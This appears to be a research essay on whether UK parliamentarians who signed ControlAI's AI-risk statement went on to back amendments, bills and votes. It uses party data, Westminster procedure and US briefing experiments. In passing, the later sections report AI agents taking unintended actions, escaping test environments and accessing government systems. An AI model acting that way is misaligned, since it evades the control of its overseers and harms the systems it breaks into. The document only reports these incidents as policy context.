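# Whether legislators' quick conversions on AI risk last and turn into votes

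## The question, and how a legislature turns opinions into law

A statement campaign is a form of lobbying in which an advocacy group asks legislators to sign a short text with no legal force. The group usually briefs each legislator first, often in a single meeting, and publishes the names as they come in. Campaigners have used versions of this method on nuclear weapons, climate change, tuition fees and taxes, and more recently on advanced AI. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, began approaching members of the UK Parliament in December 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group's statement in favour of binding AI regulation had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026.

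It is much less clear what a campaign gains from a list like that. The text changes no law and doesn't oblige anyone to vote a particular way. The published list doesn't show whether a signatory changed their mind for good after the briefing, had held the same view for years, or signed because a colleague asked and forgot about it by the following week.

### From a briefing to a law

The route from a briefing to a law has six stages: the briefing, a belief, a signature, a further public act (a speech, a question to a minister, an amendment), a recorded vote, and the law. In a recorded vote, the legislature publishes how each member voted. Americans call it a roll call and the British call it a division.

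A legislator's opinion can fail to become law at any step. Legislators may attend a briefing and leave with the same opinions. A minister who is persuaded may still be unable to sign a statement, because ministers have to keep to the government's line in public. Other legislators may sign without being persuaded, because signing demands so little of them. Since signatures don't reliably show private opinion, "conversion" here means only a move from no public position, or an opposing one, to public support. After signing, the main danger is inattention, because legislators deal with many subjects and a signature doesn't make them return to this one. There may then be no vote at all, or the vote may be on a detailed bill that a signatory dislikes despite agreeing with the whole statement. A bill that passes one chamber can also fail in the other.

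The stages also don't have to come in order. A government that fears losing a vote can concede beforehand, and the campaign's success then doesn't appear in the voting record.

Three questions follow: whether the change of position lasts, whether signing predicts what a legislator does later when acting on that position has a downside, and whether colleagues who never had the briefing follow those who did. The third matters because 125 people across two chambers are far short of a majority in either, so a campaign that persuades only the legislators it meets has to meet a very large number of them.

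### Position-taking

The standard account of why legislators sign things comes from the political scientist David Mayhew. In *Congress*, first published in 1974, Mayhew (2004) argued that members of Congress want above all to win re-election and that this explains most of what they do. They pursue re-election in three ways. They advertise, which means making their names familiar. They claim credit for particular benefits, such as a dam or a grant for the district. And they take positions, which means publicly saying things that voters or other people who matter to them will like.

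To claim credit, a legislator has to do work behind the scenes and make the claim believable, whereas taking a position requires only words. *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (Highton and Rocca, 2005) cites Mayhew's point that politicians are often rewarded for the position itself and not for any effect it has. On this view, a legislator who signs a statement and does nothing more has already received the reward for signing. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Mayhew's book add that the positions are often vague or consensual, which fits most statements that a hundred legislators from rival parties can all sign.

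Voting is also a way of taking a position, and Highton and Rocca point out that most research on position-taking has studied roll calls. Votes differ from statements in how politically difficult they are. A legislator who is present for a vote has to choose a side or visibly avoid choosing, whereas one who doesn't sign a statement has taken no position and shouldn't be counted as an opponent. A vote can also defy the party leadership, and a bill has to settle who pays, which a statement can leave out.

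The size of the electoral reward is uncertain. In *Position-Taking and Electoral Accountability in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Bovitz and Carson (2006) set out to explain why some roll-call votes had observable effects on members' election results while others had none. If many actual votes have no electoral effect, signing a statement on a subject few voters follow probably brings little reward or punishment. Members of the House of Lords, the UK's unelected second chamber, have no electoral motive, so they must sign for other reasons, such as conviction, reputation or friendship.

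### Westminster: free signatures and whipped votes

The House of Commons has long had an official form of signed statement called the early day motion, a short text that one MP submits and others may sign. UK Parliament's *Early Day Motions* describes these motions as a way to express an opinion or publicise a cause, and notes that they are rarely debated.

Holden Bates (2026) counted 50,849 of these motions between 1989 and 2019, with 1,968,850 signatures, or about 1,143 for each MP who signed any. Jeremy Corbyn signed 19,460. The average Conservative signed 140 and the average Labour MP 533. An MP who has signed five hundred motions clearly hasn't made a commitment each time. The political scientist Philip Cowley argues in The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* that a single motion can be mere noise, but that the pattern across thousands of them does carry information about MPs. He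 also found that 452 motions passed 200 signatures between 1989 and 2019 and that none has done so since, which he could not explain. A hundred names on a statement are therefore more notable today than they would have been twenty years ago, at least compared with the number of signatures motions now get.

Votes in the Commons work very differently because of the whip, a term for both a party's written instruction on how to vote and the officials who enforce it. The Institute for Government's *Whips* explains that parties underline the instruction once, twice or three times to show how important the vote is. An MP who defies a three-line whip may miss out on promotion and can lose membership of the parliamentary party, as seven Labour MPs did in July 2024 after voting against the government over the two-child benefit cap. On some questions of conscience, the parties allow a free vote, with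 no instruction. Discipline is looser in the Lords.

Cowley's *Rebel Rebel* covers all 515 divisions of the session from July 2024 to April 2026. At least one Labour MP voted against the whip in only 45 of them, about 9%, and the median rebellion involved four MPs. Cowley measures unity with the Rice index, which is the absolute difference between the percentages of a party's voting members who vote aye and no. It runs from 0 for an even split to 100 for a unanimous vote. Labour averaged 97.3. On assisted dying, where MPs had a free vote, Labour's score was under 30 every time and once fell to 9.0, a split of roughly 54.5 to 45.5.

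So there was considerable private disagreement inside the party, and the whip hid nearly all of it. This makes UK voting records a poor way to judge a statement campaign. If signatories and non-signatories in the governing party all vote as instructed, signing will appear to predict nothing, even where it reflected a real change of mind. The Commons also has no formal way to abstain, so in the record an MP who stays away in protest looks the same as one who is ill. The record also omits concessions. In July 2025 ministers dropped the most contested part of a welfare bill, the changes to a disability benefit, hours before its first big vote because they feared losing. Forty-nine Labour MPs still voted against what was left, and the government won. The division list shows that the rebels lost, although they had already got much of what they wanted.

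MPs' opinions can't become law without a vote. Whether there is one depends on the House of Commons' Standing Order No. 14, which gives government business precedence at every sitting, with some exceptions. Russell and Gover's *Taking Back Control* explains that a minister announces the following week's business each Thursday, and MPs may object but cannot change it. The rule sets aside some days for the opposition and for backbenchers (MPs who hold no government or opposition post), but ministers choose when those days fall. During the Brexit disputes, ministers gave the opposition no days for five months.

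A backbencher can try to change the law by introducing a private member's bill. Thirteen Fridays in each session are available for these bills. According to Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*, the share that became law in the sessions between 2010 and 2024 ranged from 2.5% to 8.1%. The success rate was much higher for the twenty MPs drawn by lot at the start of each session, who get first claim on the Fridays. Well over a third of their bills became law over those years. MPs can also introduce a bill with a ten-minute speech, but fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 800 bills that began this way became law. Even a bill with a good place in the Friday schedule can fail, because speeches have no time limit and a few opponents can talk until the time runs out.

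In *Private Members' Bills in Westminster and Beyond*, Dixon and Griffiths (2024) distinguish "functional" bills, which their sponsors intend to become law, from "expressive" ones, which are used to argue a case. Most ten-minute bills are clearly expressive. Introducing one after signing a statement is a further public act that takes more effort than signing, but it is still much closer to position-taking than to legislation.

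### Congress: leaders who control the floor

Members of the US Congress have more freedom in how they vote. Their parties also have whips, but primary voters choose the candidates, so party leaders have less to threaten members with. The main obstacle is getting a bill onto the agenda. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House majority leader, working with the Speaker, schedules bills for the floor. A bill that the leadership dislikes can wait for years no matter how many members support it.

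The one way round them is a discharge petition, which can force a vote if 218 of the House's 435 members sign it. For most of the procedure's history, this rarely worked. Leader's Edge (2026), citing the Brookings Institution, reports that about 4% of the 676 petitions filed since 1935 gathered enough signatures, and that seven bills became law this way. Members have recently used it much more. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) counted eight successful petitions in the current Congress by May 2026, one of which had produced a law. Several of the other bills had passed the House and then stalled in the Senate.

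Signing one of these petitions becomes politically riskier as the count rises. Leader's Edge observes that early signers can tell the leadership they were only posturing and didn't expect the petition to succeed, an excuse late signers don't have. Those who finally sign sometimes have little left to lose. When a petition on records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein reached 218 names in November 2026, ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) reported that every Democrat had signed, along with four Republicans who were all about to leave the House.

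A veterans' bill from the same autumn had far more support than the signatures on its petition suggested. The Major Richard Star Act would let more veterans with combat injuries draw their full military pension and full disability benefit together. Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) describes ample support in both parties and years of delay because nobody could agree on how to fund the estimated $11 billion cost. A petition launched in May got its 218th signature in September, with only a handful of Republicans among the signers. The House passed the bill on 12 November (Oliverio, *House passes bill to expand benefits for combat-injured veterans*, 2026) by 392 votes to 18 (Bureaucracy Times, *The Star Act Passes 392 to 18*, 2026), though it still needs to pass the Senate. At least 174 members therefore voted for a bill whose petition they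 had not signed. The signatures understated support because signing meant defying the leadership, while voting yes was easy. When signing a statement is easy and voting is harder, the list of names will more likely overstate support.

### Selection and effect

Suppose that 100 legislators sign a statement and 80 of them later vote for a bill in line with it. If 75 of the 100 would have voted yes without being asked to sign, then signing added five votes, though the campaign will want to claim all 80.

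The other 75 are a selection effect, a difference between signatories and everyone else that existed before anyone signed. It arises easily because legislators who already worry about AI risk are more likely to accept a meeting about it. Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not solve the problem. If 40% of non-signatories vote yes, the gap is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points, of which 75 − 40 = 35 are selection and only 80 − 75 = 5 are effect. That split depends on the 75, which is invented here and which nobody can observe in real life.

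Even with selection, the list helps predict who will vote yes, since signatories in this example are twice as likely to do so as the rest. Signing can predict behaviour very well while hardly changing it. Five votes may also be enough, since the margin shifts by ten if all five would otherwise have voted no.

The cleanest way to find the missing number is random assignment. A campaign can't make legislators sign, but it can choose at random whom to brief, or whom to brief first, since it can't meet everyone at once. It then has to compare everyone it invited, including those who declined, with everyone it didn't invite, because leaving out those who declined would reintroduce selection bias. This comparison measures the effect of being invited, including any effect of the briefing and of signing. If briefed legislators persuade colleagues in the other group, the comparison will understate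 the effect.

The number of legislators is a harder limit. An experimenter needs about 1,100 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 75% to 80% on a single vote, at the usual significance level. The House of Commons has 650 members. A study in one chamber can therefore find a large effect or rule one out, but it will usually miss a five-point effect, so a null result is weak evidence against a campaign that claims only a small effect.

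The other approach is to follow the same legislators before and after they sign, which removes the influence of their fixed characteristics, such as temperament or a safe seat. It also needs a comparison group, because opinions change for other reasons. If signatories' support for AI regulation goes from 60% to 80% while non-signatories' support goes from 30% to 45%, the effect is (80 − 60) − (45 − 30) = 5 percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is shaky for this kind of campaign, because legislators whose concern is already growing are especially likely to agree to a meeting.

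## The campaign for a UK parliamentary statement on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

ControlAI approached every UK legislator it could and briefed those who agreed to meet, so legislators who had the briefing can't be cleanly compared with those who didn't. There is, however, a list of signatories, counts from several dates, and a public record of what some signatories did next.

### The briefing and the text

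ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started the campaign. It dates the start to November 2024, while an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives December. About three policy advisers, in an organisation of nine to fifteen people, approached legislators they had never met and offered a briefing on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks, and on the risk that it could cause human extinction. They then asked each legislator to publicly support a short statement. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, writes that lawmakers often came to the meeting never having heard of the risk and left as supporters (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI's UK subscribers also sent legislators more than 10,000 emails, to which lgonza attributes five to ten signatures.

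ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. In the first, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In the second, they welcome specialised AI, for example in science and medicine, but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the UK to keep its promise to "introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

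The statement commits a signatory to less than one might expect from a campaign about extinction. Its sentence on extinction reports what other people have said, so a cautious peer could accept it without agreeing with them. The claim about security is the signatory's own. The statement doesn't mention a ban. The promise in the third paragraph comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could disagree with the government fairly comfortably by asking ministers to do what the party had already told voters it would do.

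### Who signed

The list passed 100 names in December 2025. Andrea gives more than 110 for the period up to January 2026, and lgonza gives 125 on 5 May. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) still gives "more than 125" at the end of July. The campaign gained about 100 names in its first year, about 25 in the next five months, and probably few in the nearly three months after that. Perhaps the most willing legislators signed first. The group was also working on legislation by the spring, which may have taken up the advisers' time.

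Ninety-three of the 125 sat at Westminster. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, none of which could pass a UK-wide AI law. In May, ControlAI's published list had 120 different names (one MP appeared twice): 44 MPs, 44 peers and the 32 members of devolved legislatures. The MPs came disproportionately from small parties.

| Party at the 2024 election | MPs on the list | MPs elected | Share |
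|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| SDLP and Alliance | 2 | 3 | 67% |

Fifteen of the 44 MPs on the list came from parties that won 20 seats between them. They include every Plaid Cymru MP and every Green elected in 2024, and it's hard to believe that these eight MPs changed their minds independently. In each party, one member may have brought in the others, or the party may have leaned that way already. Either would be useful to a campaigner, but neither would show that a briefing converts half of those who hear it.

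That "half" is the campaign's best-known number. The precise figure, from lgonza, is 48.5% of the politicians who had a meeting. It excludes those who already supported the cause and those who signed without a briefing, either by email or in person before the meeting started. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure persuasion, since the briefing can't have persuaded them.

A good part of the list must also have come from somewhere other than briefings. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. If each involved one politician who wasn't yet a supporter, the 48.5% signing rate implies that about 78 people signed after a briefing (0.485 × 160). That leaves about 47 of the 125 signatories, and emails from the public account for at most ten of those. This estimate is rough, because some meetings may have involved several politicians and others none who counted towards the rate. But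 it suggests that the number who signed after a briefing is closer to 80 than to the 125 that readers would probably infer from the signatory count and the claim that one in two sign after a meeting.

Even for those 80 there is no control group, so nobody knows how many would have signed if ControlAI had only emailed them the text. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk are also not typical. The list includes Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018, both of whom already knew the subject. The 48.5% could reflect a briefing that persuades nearly half of its audience or one that mostly finds people who were ready to agree, and the data don't show which.

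### A favourable evaluation

To judge whether 125 names in sixteen months was a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. They recorded how many people each campaign recruited, how long that took, how many staff it had, and what advantages it had at launch, such as public support or friends inside a party. They concluded that ControlAI's outreach was among the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found, and that further funding for it was likely to be among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction from superintelligence.

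The evaluators declare a conflict of interest and ask for criticism. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders and members include some ControlAI staff. They also disclose that they let ControlAI comment on the draft and that their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff.

The comparison supports part of the evaluators' verdict. ControlAI had few staff, no insiders and a subject that hardly any voters were asking about, whereas most of the other campaigns began with a familiar cause. The claim about speed is weaker because the evaluators count different kinds of legislators together. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or seven a month. ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords,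 so it had about 46 MPs after sixteen months, or just under three a month. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, also averaged just under three MPs a month, over five and a half years. ControlAI recruited much faster than Zero Hour only if peers and members of the devolved legislatures are included.

The evaluators' estimate that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians has a similar problem. It implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the combined size of the two Westminster chambers, but 32 of the 125 parliamentarians counted sit in neither. Counting only the 93 who do gives 6.6%. The evaluators also rate the statement as a "high" demand on signatories, the same category as publicly backing a specific bill. "Moderate" seems fairer, because the text asks for little and fits well with Labour's manifesto.

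All of this evidence concerns how quickly parliamentarians sign the statement. The evaluators say it remains to be seen whether parliamentary support will turn into policy. But their recommendation to donors requires an estimate of what a signature is worth, and they don't give one.

### An amendment on emergency shutdown

Some signatories did more than sign. Andrea credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, both held by the end of January 2026. Speaking in a debate takes preparation and puts the speaker's reasons on the record, so it is a better sign of interest than a signature, although it does not require the government to act.

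Legislation came next. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with drafting help from ControlAI. The amendment, new clause 12 or NC12, would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Before using the powers, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

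- something had compromised one or more important network and information systems;
- an AI system in a data centre had caused the problem or contributed to it;
- the problem was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have seven days to report to Parliament on any shutdown. Regulations would require data centres to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and to rehearse using it, and an operator that failed to comply would commit an offence. A company could challenge enforcement action in the High Court. But the clause provided only that regulations "may" confer the shutdown powers, so even if it had passed, no shutdown could have been ordered until a minister chose to write those regulations.

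ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence. This is generous, because the word occurs only once, in a list of topics for a report that ministers would have to publish every six months. One of these topics is AI that could escape human control, undermine national security by itself and "upend international stability", including systems people describe as superintelligent. No power or offence in the clause depends on whether a system meets that description.

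Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru cosponsored NC12. At least three of them had signed the statement. lgonza names two, Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, and there must be at least one from Plaid, since all four Plaid MPs are on ControlAI's list. Even if all eleven had signed, they and Sobel would be 12 of about 46 signatories, so at most about a quarter of the MPs who signed the statement put their names to the amendment. Some of the others may never have been asked to support it.

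The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, along with more than a dozen other proposed clauses. Valerie Vaz MP (2026), in a summary with the same title as the bill, lists three votes that day. One was on new clause 13, for a strategy on digital sovereignty, which lost by 77 to 255, and another on new clause 14, for a register of hostile foreign powers. It isn't clear whether the third was on NC12 or whether Sobel let it drop without a vote, as backbenchers often do when they expect to lose. Either way, it seems to have failed. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were still calling on the government in September to introduce powers of this kind.

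### The superintelligence bill and the letter

Sobel tried again on 8 September with a ten-minute bill of his own. ControlAI drafted this too. For months, the group had used its website to invite members to introduce a bill it had prepared.

The new bill went far beyond the statement by proposing to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* defines these as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Developers who broke the ban could face large fines or prison. The bill would also restrict the precursors of such systems and require the government to seek a worldwide ban by treaty.

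A legislator could easily support the statement and oppose a ban. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI. She may well support a ban too, but many people with those aims would not.

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that 15 former ministers signed, and names five signatories. All of the five except the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin are on ControlAI's May list.

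| Name | Statement (May list) | NC12 | September letter | Other later act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Sobel MP | Signed | Tabled it | Not known | Introduced the bill |
| John McDonnell MP | Signed | Cosponsor | Signed | None known |
| Sir Desmond Swayne MP | Signed | Cosponsor | Not known | None known |
| Ben Lake MP | Signed | Not known | Not known | Obtained a Commons debate |
| Lord Butler | Signed | Not an MP | Signed | None known |
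| Lord Goldsmith | Signed | Not an MP | Signed | None known |
| Baroness Foster | Signed | Not an MP | Signed | None known |
| Baroness Benjamin | Not listed | Not an MP | Signed | None known |

Journalists and campaigners chose to mention these names, so four out of five is a poor estimate of the overall overlap. If the letter had between 70 and 79 names, at least 14 of the 93 Westminster signatories did not sign it, and more if other newcomers like Benjamin did.

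Still, the letter is the best evidence from the UK that these conversions last a few months. At least four people who had signed a mild text by May signed a much stronger one in September, after the government had changed. For a Labour MP such as McDonnell, signing the second text meant asking the prime minister to support a bill that the government opposed. The evidence would be better if someone other than ControlAI had organised the letter, because legislators who respond twice to the same campaigners may have a lasting opinion about AI or just a good relationship with them.

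### The November dates

The second reading of Sobel's bill, its first chance of a proper debate, was due on Friday 13 November. The bill very probably wasn't debated that day, since ten-minute bills go to the back of the Friday queue. Coverage of another debate, on the risks of advanced AI, also provides indirect evidence. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and signatory, had obtained that debate.

Press reports give different dates for Lake's debate. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) gives the evening of 26 October, while *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) gives 19 November. Both articles are previews, so neither confirms that the debate took place. A postponement is the most likely explanation, because Davies describes the November debate as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced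 AI, which would be wrong if Lake had already held it in October. Davies's description would also be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier.

Lake planned to use a backbench debate to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement. A minister must attend such a debate and reply, but the government doesn't have to change anything afterwards.

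By early December 2026, the campaign had produced speeches, an amendment, a bill and a letter, but no recorded vote that could separate signatories from other MPs. A vote on the cyber bill illustrates how little such a vote might reveal. On 24 November the Commons rejected Lords Amendment 108 by 260 votes to 98. Ayes and Noes (2026), a website that publishes division lists, identifies the amendment only by its number, so this can't be read as a vote on NC12. But 258 Labour MPs voted to reject the amendment and none voted to keep it, while all four Plaid MPs voted to keep it. A whipped vote on NC12 would most likely have split along party lines too.

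### The government's refusal

Ministers said that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports the fuller reasons that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave at Labour's autumn conference. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

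Lawyers doubted the copyright argument. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. The owners of unlicensed material may sue a developer who trains a model on it, but that is different from a ban on training, and the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. British courts have not tested the point. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing cited the closest case, Getty Images' lawsuit against the AI company Stability AI. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

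The argument about infrastructure is better, but it applies only to systems built in Britain, and only until someone builds the data centres. It doesn't apply to the part of the bill that would require ministers to seek a treaty. Burnham had promised to use the G20 presidency to develop a global code on AI, so the two sides were closer on diplomacy than the refusal suggests. In a letter of 23 September to a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) also said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

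ControlAI had little direct access to ministers. From government disclosures covering the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies, across all departments. ControlAI had about one. The department then responsible for AI held 314 of the industry meetings, around five a week, and none with ControlAI. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined. The evaluators rightly warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, and that a meeting is not proof of influence. But ministers decide what the Commons votes on, and the campaign has yet to reach them, despite winning over 93 backbenchers and peers.

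### Incidents, a committee and a change of tone

The government took its own steps on AI that autumn. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that over the summer AI agents had several times taken consequential actions their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had all reported cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* on 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how the cyber bill could better protect essential services.

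A government amendment to that bill followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, ministers wanted to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objects that what appears to be the same amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

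Seven months after Sobel proposed emergency AI powers in the cyber bill, ministers added AI powers of a different kind to the same bill. Campaigners could reasonably claim to have drawn attention to the gap, but no public evidence shows that officials were responding to them, and the summer's incidents are enough to explain the change. The incidents also make it harder to judge the campaign's influence on the letter to Burnham. The legislators who signed it had just spent two months reading about AI agents breaking into other people's systems, and some would have been worried even if they had never met ControlAI.

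The same caution applies to the strongest parliamentary call for legislation so far. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended an AI safety bill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. For example, the government has no statutory right to examine models, incident reporting is not compulsory, and there is no "power to stop", which is close to what NC12 would have provided. The report cites AI agents that had escaped test environments and accessed government systems. Ten of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, reached this position without having signed ControlAI's statement. The exception, Labour's Chris Bloore, may have argued for the recommendation, or ControlAI's two years of briefings may have made the idea sound less strange.

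Byrne questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI at a hearing on 30 November. Byrne (2026) writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Burnham took up many of the committee's principles. Burnham called the day the start of a new conversation about AI, and read aloud from a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development.

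## Experiments in which legislators were briefed

Nobody knows how many of ControlAI's signatories would have signed without a briefing. Political scientists have estimated the equivalent number for some smaller campaigns in US state legislatures by randomly choosing which legislators got a briefing, a phone call or an invitation to dinner. They call these field experiments because the studies take place during a real session and concern real policies. The legislators usually don't know that anyone is studying them.

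The researchers often report an intent-to-treat estimate, which is the difference in support between everyone they assigned to a briefing, including those who declined it, and everyone else. Suppose half of the invited legislators accept, and the briefing raises support among those who attend by 10 percentage points. If the invitation has no effect on the other half, the intent-to-treat estimate is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. A campaign deciding whether to send more invitations needs this estimate rather than the 10-point effect on those who attend. ControlAI's 48.5% isn't comparable with either number, because it leaves out legislators who turned down a meeting and there is no unbriefed group to compare with.

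### Veterans' bills in a Southern state

The experiment most like a ControlAI briefing took place in 2015. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that short briefings on pending bills raised cosponsorship by 60%. Legislators cosponsor a bill by formally adding their names to a colleague's proposal. Zelizer's doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), describes the experiment in full.

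Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus of an unnamed Southern legislature. Such caucuses are voluntary groups of legislators, usually from both parties, with no formal power over bills. He wrote one-page reports on 16 bills meant to help veterans, covering the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the limit on a state scholarship, at a cost of at least $200,000 a year. For each of 76 legislators, he picked four bills at random and went through them in person. Each briefing took about 15 minutes, he says in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. He told the legislators that the caucus hadn't endorsed any of the bills, and he didn't discuss who supported them.

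The experiment randomized bills rather than legislators, so every legislator was in both the treatment and control groups, with a briefing on four bills and none on the other twelve. This removes fixed differences between legislators from the comparison. It also yields 1,216 legislator-bill pairs from 76 legislators, which eases the shortage of subjects in any study of a single chamber. ControlAI couldn't use this design with only one statement. All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting and Zelizer briefed 74 of them in person, so the intent-to-treat estimate is nearly the same as the effect of the briefing itself.

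Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the bills they weren't. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer estimates that a briefing raised cosponsorship by 5.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of that estimate, between about 1.6 and 8.4 points. The 60% is the same effect as a share of the 8.1% baseline (5.0 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 0.6).

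The 76 meetings included 304 briefings on individual bills and produced about 15 additional cosponsorships (0.05 × 304). About 26 more cosponsorships followed a briefing but would have happened anyway. ControlAI's 48.5% is comparable to the 13.5% of briefings that were followed by a cosponsorship, not to the five-point increase that the briefings caused.

The extra support seems to have come mainly from legislators who were already inclined to back the bill's sponsor. Zelizer scored each pair of legislator and sponsor by how often the legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. The briefing made little difference where the score was low. At the average score, legislators cosponsored 10.7% of bills with a briefing and 5.1% without. The pattern is statistically clear only when the score comes from the same session as the briefings, and the briefings could have affected that score.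 Scores from the previous session show a similar pattern, but it could be chance. If the pattern is real, a briefing mostly gets likely sympathisers to declare their support, and a list of names collected this way would be little help in estimating how many sceptics a campaign could win over.

Zelizer argues against the explanation that legislators hadn't heard of the bills before. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points), which everyone presumably knew about, as for bills that didn't (5.2 points).

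That comparison is too imprecise to settle the question, because the significance level Zelizer reports implies a margin of error of about eight points either way.

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error so serious that powerful lobbyists opposed the bill, and Zelizer's briefings covered it critically. Of the 55 legislators who were not briefed on this bill, 43 cosponsored it and 51 voted for it. Of the 21 who were briefed, 13 cosponsored it and 16 voted for it. Both rates were about 16 points lower among the briefed legislators, but with so few people, either gap could be partly due to chance. Zelizer also warns against reading much into one bill that he picked out afterwards. No other bill in the study drew any votes against, so all of the experiment's evidence about recorded votes comes from these 76 legislators.

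Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators cared whether the bill was well made. This is less reassuring given that the sponsor had corrected the error before the floor debate, so the briefed legislators were holding back from a bill that no longer had the defect they had heard about. Apparently a briefing can keep influencing legislators after it is out of date, at least for a few weeks.

The setting favoured a large effect. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans. After the legislature abolished its committee on veterans' affairs, the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Legislators lacked information about veterans' issues, and few had any reason to resist it. Zelizer chose the subject partly for ethical reasons. Party leaders and the bills' sponsors had approved the project, but he didn't tell the other legislators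 that he would study their behaviour, and he kept to broadly popular issues to avoid doing harm. Researchers who follow the same rule will mostly study subjects on which briefings are most likely to work.

### The same information from a lobbyist

A 2016 experiment in the same legislature added a lobbyist. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report in *The Limits of Lobbying* that they assigned 24 legislators to a citizen advocate, 29 to a staffer from the veterans caucus and 28 to neither. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who had interviewed state legislators on his own public-access television show. He and the staffer gave the same kind of face-to-face briefing on four bills chosen at random from 16.

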